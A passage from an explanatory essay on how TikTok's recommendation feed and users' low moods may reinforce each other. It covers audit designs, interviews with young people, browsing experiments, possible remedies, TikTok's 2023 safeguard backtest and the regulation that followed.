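Mood is only one reason someone's viewing might change. A person may get bored, become curious about a creator, or start watching videos a classmate mentioned. Events offline can change both mood and viewing. A young woman called Manon told Amnesty International that after a close friend died, she saw only videos about death and suicide for two months. Grief may have changed what she lingered on, and her feed may then have prolonged the grief. Comparing her feed with a script's couldn't separate these two effects.

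The platform may also get better at choosing sad videos for a particular person. If Jodie likes sad songs but not confessions to the camera, and her feed gradually replaces the confessions with songs, she'll linger on a larger share of its sad videos even if her mood stays the same. A script that treats all sad videos alike would miss this, so its rule has to capture her narrower tastes. Researchers could check the rule by testing it on viewing from the first two weeks that they hadn't used to build it. If it predicts that viewing poorly, a gap would open even if Jodie never changed.

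To find out whether the feed causes the change, researchers would have to vary the feed at random. They could limit sad videos in half of the participants' feeds, leave the other half alone, and ask everyone about their mood several times a day. Other influences on mood, such as bereavements and exams, should affect both groups about equally. If people with ordinary feeds became more inclined to linger on sad videos than people with limited ones, the feed would have caused the difference. The mood ratings would help show whether the feed changed people's taste by changing their mood, though mood and taste could also change together without one causing the other.

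*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* offers a model for this kind of experiment in politics. Participants used a version of YouTube whose recommendations the researchers controlled, and after each video they chose the next one from four options. In one version, three of the four shared the last video's political slant, and in the other the options were evenly split. Participants could watch up to five videos in a session. The researchers measured their choices and found a limited effect on their attitudes. Five videos might be too few to reveal a slow change in mood. TikTok could study a much longer period because, as Tubefilter (2026) reports, it kept about 15 million users on the older feed as a control group.

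### Counterfactual bots on YouTube

The existing design that comes closest to comparing a person with a script is the "counterfactual bots" that Hosseinmardi and colleagues used on YouTube in a 2024 PNAS study. Nielsen, an audience-measurement company, had recorded the desktop browsing of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. From these records, the researchers took 125 stretches of 120 videos each, 32 from people who watched mainly centrist news and 93 from people who watched far-right videos in varying amounts.

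Four logged-in bots shared the first 60 videos of each stretch. They played each one for half as long as the real user had, up to ten minutes, and also halved the pauses. The bots then separated, one watching the user's next 60 videos and the other three following YouTube's recommendations. Of these three, one always took the top video in the sidebar, another picked at random from the top 30 there, and the last picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage. With repetitions, this produced 1,304 separate viewing paths. The researchers then calculated

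$$\text{preference} = y_{\text{user}} - y_{\text{rule}}$$

where $y_{\text{user}}$ is the partisan score of what the user watched and $y_{\text{rule}}$ is the score of what a rule-following bot watched. A positive result means that the user's own choices were more partisan than the recommendations alone would have produced.

In a regression that adjusted for earlier viewing, the estimated preference was 0.016 for random sidebar choices, 0.029 for the top sidebar recommendation and 0.047 for the homepage. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.08, so these preferences ranged from a fifth to three-fifths of a standard deviation. They hardly changed over the 60 videos. They might have grown if users and recommendations had been pushing each other toward extremes, but 60 videos is a short time to see that.

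In most comparisons, people who watched a burst of far-right videos just before the bots separated went on to watch more partisan videos than the bots that followed recommendations from the same history. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that a burst reflects a change in the person, not a sudden increase in recommendations for such videos. A run of sad videos might similarly result from a bad day that began offline.

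However, their "preference" is broader than the gap between Jodie and her script. After the first 60 videos, the rule-following bots stop following the user's tastes and take whatever YouTube offers. The gap between the user and these bots therefore includes tastes the user had all along as well as any changes, so a user whose tastes never changed would still show a gap. To isolate the changes, the researchers would need a fifth bot that kept choosing by the rule the user followed in the first half.

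A second experiment tested how long YouTube's recommendations reflected an interest that a user had dropped. Each bot copied one of 44 far-right viewing histories for 30 or 120 videos, then switched to the history of someone who watched moderate content. The sidebar stopped recommending far-right videos after roughly 30 moderate ones, however long the earlier history was. The homepage took longer, especially after the long history, and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 moderate ones. A similar test on TikTok could show how long a feed keeps showing sad videos after someone starts to feel better.

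### What the same test would need for sad videos

Most of what such a study needs already exists. Kaplan and colleagues have shown how to copy an account in TikTok's phone app, and the Washington Post persuaded nearly 900 people to donate their viewing histories. Homa Hosseinmardi and Amir Ghasemian worked on both the UCLA audit and the counterfactual bots.

Old viewing histories would be a poor starting point, though. Some videos disappear before anyone can replay them, as happened in Amnesty International's test, and the recommender may have changed. The YouTube bots ran in early 2023 on histories up to 15 months old, and replayed months of viewing in two or three days. Viewing histories also don't record how people felt, and researchers can't reliably recover that years later. Researchers studying mood would do better to recruit people now, copy their accounts within days, and run the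 copies at each person's viewing speed.

The script would also need a different kind of rule. The YouTube bots differed in which video they clicked, but TikTok chooses the next video itself, so a TikTok script would have to imitate how long the person stays on each one. Each video would also need its own label, because the same TikTok creator might post a joke one day and something despairing the next. Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave every video on a channel the same partisan score and had no score for 20% of the videos.

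Recruiting the right people could be harder than running the scripts. Heavy far-right viewing appeared in about 1% of the YouTube histories, so the researchers deliberately included more of it. If heavy viewing of sad videos were equally rare, the Post's group would contain about nine such people. A study would need to seek out heavy viewers and also include mildly interested ones, whose feeds may have the most room to change.

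The design has an ethical advantage in that nobody has to receive a sadder feed for the experiment. But if the researchers saw a struggling teenager's feed fill with self-harm videos, they could hardly just keep recording, so they would need to agree in advance when to step in. Stepping in would end the comparison for the people whose feeds had drifted furthest, and the study would probably underestimate the largest effects as a result.

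### Do feeds change moods, and do moods change viewing?

Until someone runs that test, the evidence about people comes from less controlled sources. One of the most direct accounts of a feed lowering someone's mood comes from inside TikTok. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2024), from a lawsuit against the company, quotes employees who had opened test accounts to see how quickly they would fall into negative "filter bubbles". One wrote that it took 20 minutes after following several accounts that posted sad content. The employee added that the density of negative videos "makes me lower down mood and increase my sadness feelings", even though they had been in high spirits lately.

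The state had blacked out this passage, but the redactions were faulty. Allyn, Goodman and Kerr (2024) reported for NPR in *States probed TikTok for years* that Kentucky Public Radio had published excerpts before a judge sealed the complaint. A TikTok spokesman said the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context.

The employee was in good spirits beforehand, so it's less likely that a low mood came first. But this is one person who was looking for negative content and may have expected to find it upsetting. Following accounts is also a more explicit signal than lingering, so the 20 minutes can't be compared with the times in audits that relied on lingering alone. The employee doesn't mention whether the lower mood changed what they watched next. If it did, it completed a mood loop, and the test was no longer measuring the estimate loop alone.

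#### What young people describe

Several young people whom Amnesty International interviewed in France in 2025 described the whole loop. Maëllys, who was 17, first used TikTok for dances and film scenes. At 12 or 13, she began to receive sad videos and liked them because she related to them. Soon her whole feed was about sadness and depression. "The more you watch, the deeper you sink," she said, calling it a "vicious circle". She said she had felt listened to at first but then withdrew, believing only people on TikTok understood her. After years of counselling and several hospital stays, she still uses the app but feels better able to avoid such videos when they appear.

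Maëlle, 18, had already begun to harm herself when she noticed a song about dark moments. She watched more and more videos that used it, and they gradually became darker. The videos made her feel less alone, but also guilty for not doing as badly as the people in them. Later, when she no longer had the energy for sport and barely attended classes, she used TikTok to keep busy. Low mood can therefore affect how much someone watches as well as which videos they linger on. In the script comparison, the copied account would have to keep to her earlier viewing hours, or researchers could mistake the effect of the extra hours for a change in her preferences.

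These accounts suggest how a mood loop might work, but they can't show how common one is. Amnesty found its interviewees through Algos Victima, a collective of French families who are taking legal action against TikTok. They included three young people who had experienced depression or self-harm, all looking back over several years. Someone whose sad feed had helped, or had bored them after a week, would be unlikely to join such a group. The interviewees also couldn't know what their feeds would have shown if their moods had stayed the same. The mother of another interviewee, Édouard, said the videos hadn't started his distress but had increased it tenfold. She may well be right, but one family's experience can't show how his depression would have developed without the videos.

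Feeling worse can also lead someone to stop watching. A 30-year-old woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder told the Washington Post that she had temporarily quit TikTok because it was making her symptoms worse, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A study that counted only people still scrolling at the end would leave her out.

#### What experiments on web browsing found

The best controlled evidence that mood affects what people browse, and that what they browse affects their mood, comes from Kelly and Sharot's web-browsing research. In two of their studies, people browsed freely for 20 or 30 minutes at a time and rated their mood before and after. Software scored how negative the text of each page was. The links between mood and negative text were weak, and mood beforehand accounted for only about 1% of the differences in how negative people's pages were.

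To test cause and effect, a third study randomly assigned 55 people to read two very negative pages and 47 to read two neutral ones. The negative pages clearly lowered mood. Which pages people read explained about 15% of the differences in mood that remained after adjusting for earlier mood, age and gender. Everyone then browsed freely for ten minutes, and those who had read the negative pages chose more negative pages than the others did, by 0.44 standard deviations.

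This is good evidence that content can change mood, but weaker evidence that mood then changes what people choose. The paper's summary says that the researchers manipulated both mood and pages, but the third study changed mood only through the pages. Someone who has just read about a disaster may look up more about it out of curiosity, whatever their mood. To separate the effects of mood and curiosity, researchers could lower people's moods with something unrelated to the pages, such as music, and then see what they read.

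The participants were also adults, and the software scored text but not video. The analysis excluded password-protected pages, which include much of social media. MediaTicino's *Web browsing reflects and shapes mood* (2024) notes that the wider evidence on whether the internet and social media harm mental health is inconsistent.

The experiment gives a rough idea of how strong a mood loop might be without a recommender. The negative pages were about 2.5 standard deviations more negative than average, and people's later choices were 0.44 standard deviations more negative than the control group's. The two figures aren't quite on the same scale, because the first describes single pages and the second describes people's averages. But people's later choices seem to have reflected only a fraction of the negativity they were shown, and a loop that passes on only a fraction each time fades out unless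 something adds to it.

A personalised feed could strengthen the loop Kelly and Sharot found by responding to each small change in viewing with more of the same content. They mention that recommendation algorithms might strengthen it, but they didn't test this. In the toy model, a modest rise in the mildly interested viewer's preference tripled the sad share of the feed. Even a weak effect of mood on viewing could therefore matter on a feed like TikTok's, especially for people whose feeds have not yet drifted.

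## Which remedies act on the loop that the audits show?

The mood loop and the estimate loop both work through the user estimate, so a remedy that makes the feed respond less to lingering weakens both, even if nobody knows how strongly sad videos affect people's moods. Other remedies, such as helplines and reminders to take a break, are meant to help the viewer without changing the feed.

| Remedy | What it changes | What a scripted account can test |
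|---|---|---|
| Giving watch time less weight | How much lingering moves the user estimate | Whether the feed drifts less |
| "Not interested" button | The user estimate, when the viewer presses it | Whether pressing it makes sad videos rarer |
| Resetting the feed | The user estimate, which starts again from nothing | How quickly the drift returns |
| Spacing out similar videos | How the user estimate shapes the next feed | Whether sad videos become rarer or only more scattered |
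| Time limits and breaks | How long a person watches | Not whether anyone stops or feels better |
| Helplines | Where a person turns for help | Only whether the platform displays them |

Remedies meant to change how a person uses the app, such as time limits, have to be tested on people. TikTok ran one such test, according to NPR's 2024 report on the Kentucky complaint, and a prompt after an hour of use reduced teenagers' average time in the app from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. Even an effective time limit would only spread the drift over more days, because the feed responds to each video watched.

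Helplines often appear only when a user searches. *Senators demand answers from TikTok About 'depraved' experiment* (Carville, 2026) reports that in March 2023, when a congressman questioned TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, about a teenager's death, Chew said the company offers mental health resources to users who search for suicide content. Those resources may help people who search, but the feeds of the Wall Street Journal's kentucky_96 and Amnesty International's bots filled with sad videos without any searches.

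### How far could each remedy go?

In the toy model, a script that is three times as likely to linger on a sad video as on any other video ends up with a feed in which 58% of the videos are sad. The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what each remedy that acts on the estimate loop could achieve.

| Change to the toy model | Sad share settles near |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| Never two sad videos in a row | 50% |
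| No more than one sad video in five | 20% |
| Half of the feed unpersonalised, up from 30% | 31% |
| The platform acts as if $r$ were 1.5 instead of 3 | 24% |
| One reset | 58% again |

Of the two spacing rules, the ban on consecutive sad videos hardly lowers their share of the feed, because it still allows every second video to be sad. The limit of one in five lowers the share but doesn't change the platform's estimate of the user. With that limit in place, 43% of the videos the script lingers on are still sad, and if the platform lifted the limit, more than 30% of the next batch would be sad.

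A platform could reduce the effective $r$ by giving watch time less weight, or the viewer could do so by pressing the "not interested" button. If the script lingers on 60% of sad videos but cancels half of those signals with the button, signals remain for 30% of sad videos, compared with 20% of other videos, so $r$ is 1.5. That is barely above the level at which drift starts, which is why the share of sad videos falls so far. If the button cancelled only a third of the signals, the share would settle near 45%.

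The button works only if the viewer wants fewer sad videos. Jodie, who lingers on them because they match how she feels, has no reason to press it. A script that presses it every time can test what the button does, but not whether anyone in Jodie's position would use it. Giving watch time less weight would require no action from her, and it would also help people who linger out of alarm or curiosity. But if the platform relied more on likes, a teenager who likes sad videos could still end up with a feed full of them.

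A reset erases the recommender's estimate of what the viewer prefers, but not the preference itself. The script's feed drops back to 5% sad videos, then climbs as it did the first time, reaching half after five batches. A reset could help Jodie's friend much more, because the friend had no preference for sad videos until the feed filled with them. The feed can stay at 5% if that preference fades as soon as the sad videos do, but it will be half sad again after about five batches if the low mood outlasts the reset. A scripted test would therefore underestimate how much a reset helps people whose mood recovers with the feed.

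An audit could compare these remedies by letting a large set of accounts drift under one rule, then splitting them at random. Some would press "not interested" on every sad video, some would reset the feed, and some would only skip. The last group matters because skipping alone has an effect. In the UCLA audit, accounts that avoided mental-health videos received far fewer of them without pressing anything. The accounts that reset their feeds would have to keep lingering as before, since a reset followed by skipping would test two remedies at once.

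### What TikTok announced in 2021

TikTok's best-known safeguard against drift is spacing out similar videos. In December 2021, its *An update on our work to safeguard and diversify recommendations* described tests of ways to avoid recommending a series of similar videos. Tubefilter notes that the examples were extreme dieting or fitness, sadness, and breakups, and that TikTok was concerned about content that is "fine as a single video but problematic if viewed in clusters".

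Axios' *TikTok tackles filter bubbles* (2021) reported that TikTok had a second aim, which was to check whether its system recommended content that could damage someone's health if it made up most of what they watched. This aim concerns how much of the feed such videos take up, while the first concerns the order of videos. A platform could therefore achieve the first aim and still leave a feed half full of sad videos, as happens in the toy model.

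### The users TikTok kept on the older feed

In August 2026, Bloomberg reported on a confidential TikTok document from March 2023 that is under court seal. According to The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users "by design"*, the document describes a backtest, an experiment in which a platform keeps a random group of users on the older version of a feature for comparison. TikTok withheld the new safeguard from 10% of its US users, about 15 million people, for up to a year to find out whether the safer feed made people use the app less. Carville quotes the document, which describes the decision as "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact" on daily users and other core metrics.

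One of those users was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York State. TikTok's system selected him at random on 25 January 2022, and he died by suicide the following month. TikTok compiled the document after Bloomberg Businessweek asked about the safety of teenagers. The company reviewed the 7,563 videos he saw in his last two weeks, about 540 a day. It found that 73% had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles but followed its rules, and almost 10% broke them. According to Reddick (2026), in *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*, the rules in question were those about normalising suicide or self-harm.

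Perfect enforcement of TikTok's rules would therefore have removed about a tenth of the videos. Most of the rest were of a kind that TikTok had called acceptable as single videos, and according to the document, TikTok's safeguard against clusters of them "did not take effect on this user by design".

His record can't show how much the safeguard would have changed, because nobody knows what his feed would have contained with it. Outside audits have since found feeds that were about half mental-health videos while TikTok said such safeguards were in place. TikTok reviewed this account because of what happened to him, so it can't represent the 15 million. A list of videos also can't establish why someone died. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and in any group of 15 million people some will die by suicide within a year, whatever their feeds contain. His parents sued TikTok for wrongful death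 in 2023. A judge dismissed the case in 2025 under Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what users post, and an appeal is pending.

#### What TikTok has answered

TikTok told Bloomberg that it was "deeply committed to the safety and well-being of users" and that it invests heavily in detecting and removing content that breaks its rules. It called the test routine and said it had since refined its testing. The document had recommended shrinking the comparison group to less than 1% of users and the test to seven days. A former leader in TikTok's trust and safety team, who hadn't known about the test at the time, told Bloomberg that such tests are common. But he thought the group in this one was too large and that TikTok should have excluded minors and content such as videos about suicide.

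On 19 August, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal sent TikTok 13 questions, with a deadline of 1 September (U.S. Senate, 2026). They accepted that companies commonly test whether features work, but objected that TikTok seemed fixated on engagement and had included minors in the test. They asked how many minors were in each group, which metrics TikTok used and whether it had assessed the risks beforehand. In the ninth question, they asked how well the safeguard reduced exposure to repetitive, potentially harmful content, and requested the complete results for both groups.

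After the deadline, News 12 reported that TikTok had not publicly responded to the allegations. *Blumenthal questions TikTok about safety features* (Roman, 2026) reports that Blumenthal called the test "potentially illegal" on 2 September. The following month, New York's attorney general added the experiment to the state's lawsuit against the company. Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026) reports that TikTok confirmed in a court filing that its tests may leave some users on "the original experience". TikTok denied that this makes the platform less safe for them.

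That denial is hard to reconcile with the claim that the safeguard protects people. If users without it were just as safe, it did little for the 90% who had it. When the test began, TikTok may not have known whether the safeguard protected people, and finding out would have been a good reason to run the test. But the published accounts of the document describe a test of how much people used the app. They don't compare how many sad videos the two groups saw or include any measure of how users felt.

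### What an experiment like this could show

An outside auditor can't switch TikTok's safeguard off, so an audit of a feed that is 45% mental-health videos can't show whether the share would have been 46% or 80% without it. TikTok could find out by comparing users randomly assigned to have the safeguard on or off.

The comparison could also have tested for a mood loop if TikTok had shown both groups the same few sad videos after a month. If people on the older feed had lingered on them longer, that would have meant the feed had changed how people respond to such videos. TikTok would still have needed to ask people how they felt, since they might have lingered longer out of habit.

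An average over everyone could hide the effect. Suppose the safeguard matters only for the 1% of users whose feeds would otherwise fill with sad videos, and improves their wellbeing by 0.2 standard deviations. Over all users, the improvement is 0.002 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations, researchers need about

$$n = \frac{16}{d^2}$$

people in each group. That is 4 million people per group if they survey users at random, but only 400 if they can pick out the 1% in advance. They would have to pick them by what they watched before the experiment began, because the safeguard itself affects whose feed drifts afterwards.

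Measuring exposure takes far fewer people than TikTok used. If the share of sad content in a feed typically varies by 15 points from user to user, 3,600 people per group are enough to detect a one-point difference in the average. Detecting small changes in use requires a much larger group. If half of all users open the app on a given day, TikTok can detect a change of about 0.04 percentage points in that figure with a comparison group of 15 million, and a change of about 0.11 points with a group of 1.5 million. By this estimate, the extra 13.5 million people only helped TikTok measure more precisely how much the safeguard reduced use.

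The seven-day limit that the document recommended protects the comparison group, and a week is long enough to see feeds diverge, at least for heavy users. But it is probably too short to show whether people's moods or habits change. Excluding minors has a similar drawback, since the results might not apply to the people of most concern. One way around both problems is to leave the existing safeguard on for everyone and give a random group a stronger one. Nobody would have less protection than before, and the test could run for months.

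Hidden experiments also complicate outside audits. If TikTok assigned new accounts the same way as existing ones, a researcher who opened ten US accounts during the backtest had a 65% chance of getting at least one on the older feed, with no way of knowing which. That could be one reason accounts that behave identically receive different feeds.

### Do the safeguards show up in audits?

Amnesty International's 2025 study in France found no sign that TikTok was breaking up clusters of similar videos. In the UCLA audit, mental-health videos made up 45% of the feeds of accounts that lingered on them, so any limit on their overall share was loose.

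That percentage can't rule out a rule against consecutive mental health videos, but the recordings behind it could. If 45% of a feed's videos are about mental health and their order is random, both videos will be on that subject in about 20% of neighbouring pairs, or about 40 pairs in 200 videos. A working rule would leave hardly any such pairs, while a feed that delivers the videos in clusters would contain more than 40. Researchers could count the pairs in data they already have, though they would need to allow for labelling errors, which can create or hide pairs.

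Pecher and colleagues' accounts received almost no TikTok videos about climate change, despite strong signals of interest. If TikTok was suppressing the subject, rather than just lacking videos about it, it could presumably suppress sad videos too. But that would also remove videos in which people describe recovering or asking for help.

### What can regulators require?

The senators' letter has no subpoena power, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *TikTok's safety experiment*, so TikTok does not have to answer the question about exposure. Courts and regulators can do more. The March 2023 document became public only because TikTok had to hand it over in litigation.

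In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their recommendations create, and it lets the European Commission demand internal data. The Commission has preliminarily found that TikTok did too little about such risks, and TikTok disputes this. Such a finding concerns the whole system, so it can cover a feed even when each video in it follows the rules.

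The strictest duties in the UK's Online Safety Act apply to particular kinds of content. Since July 2025, platforms have had to keep material that encourages suicide or self-harm away from children. This duty covers the smaller part of what TikTok found in its 2023 review. Stanciuc reports that Ofcom, which enforces the act, opened a child safety investigation in July 2026.

In the United States, the Kids Online Safety Act would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent harms to minors such as anxiety and depression. A Senate committee advanced it on 5 August 2026, but the House has passed a version without that duty, and Reddick considers the bill unlikely to become law this session. Settlements may change feeds sooner. Meta has agreed with nearly every state to change how its platforms operate and to pay up to $18 billion. According to Claims Journal, $5.3 billion of that depends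 on TikTok and Snap committing to similar changes and making comparable contributions.

For sad content, a regulator could limit drift itself, for example by capping the share of teenagers' accounts whose feeds are more than a third despairing videos over a week. The platform would report this share from its own records, using a definition of "despairing" that the regulator had approved. Auditors could then use scripted accounts to check from outside whether the feed of an account that lingers on every sad video stays below the one-third threshold.
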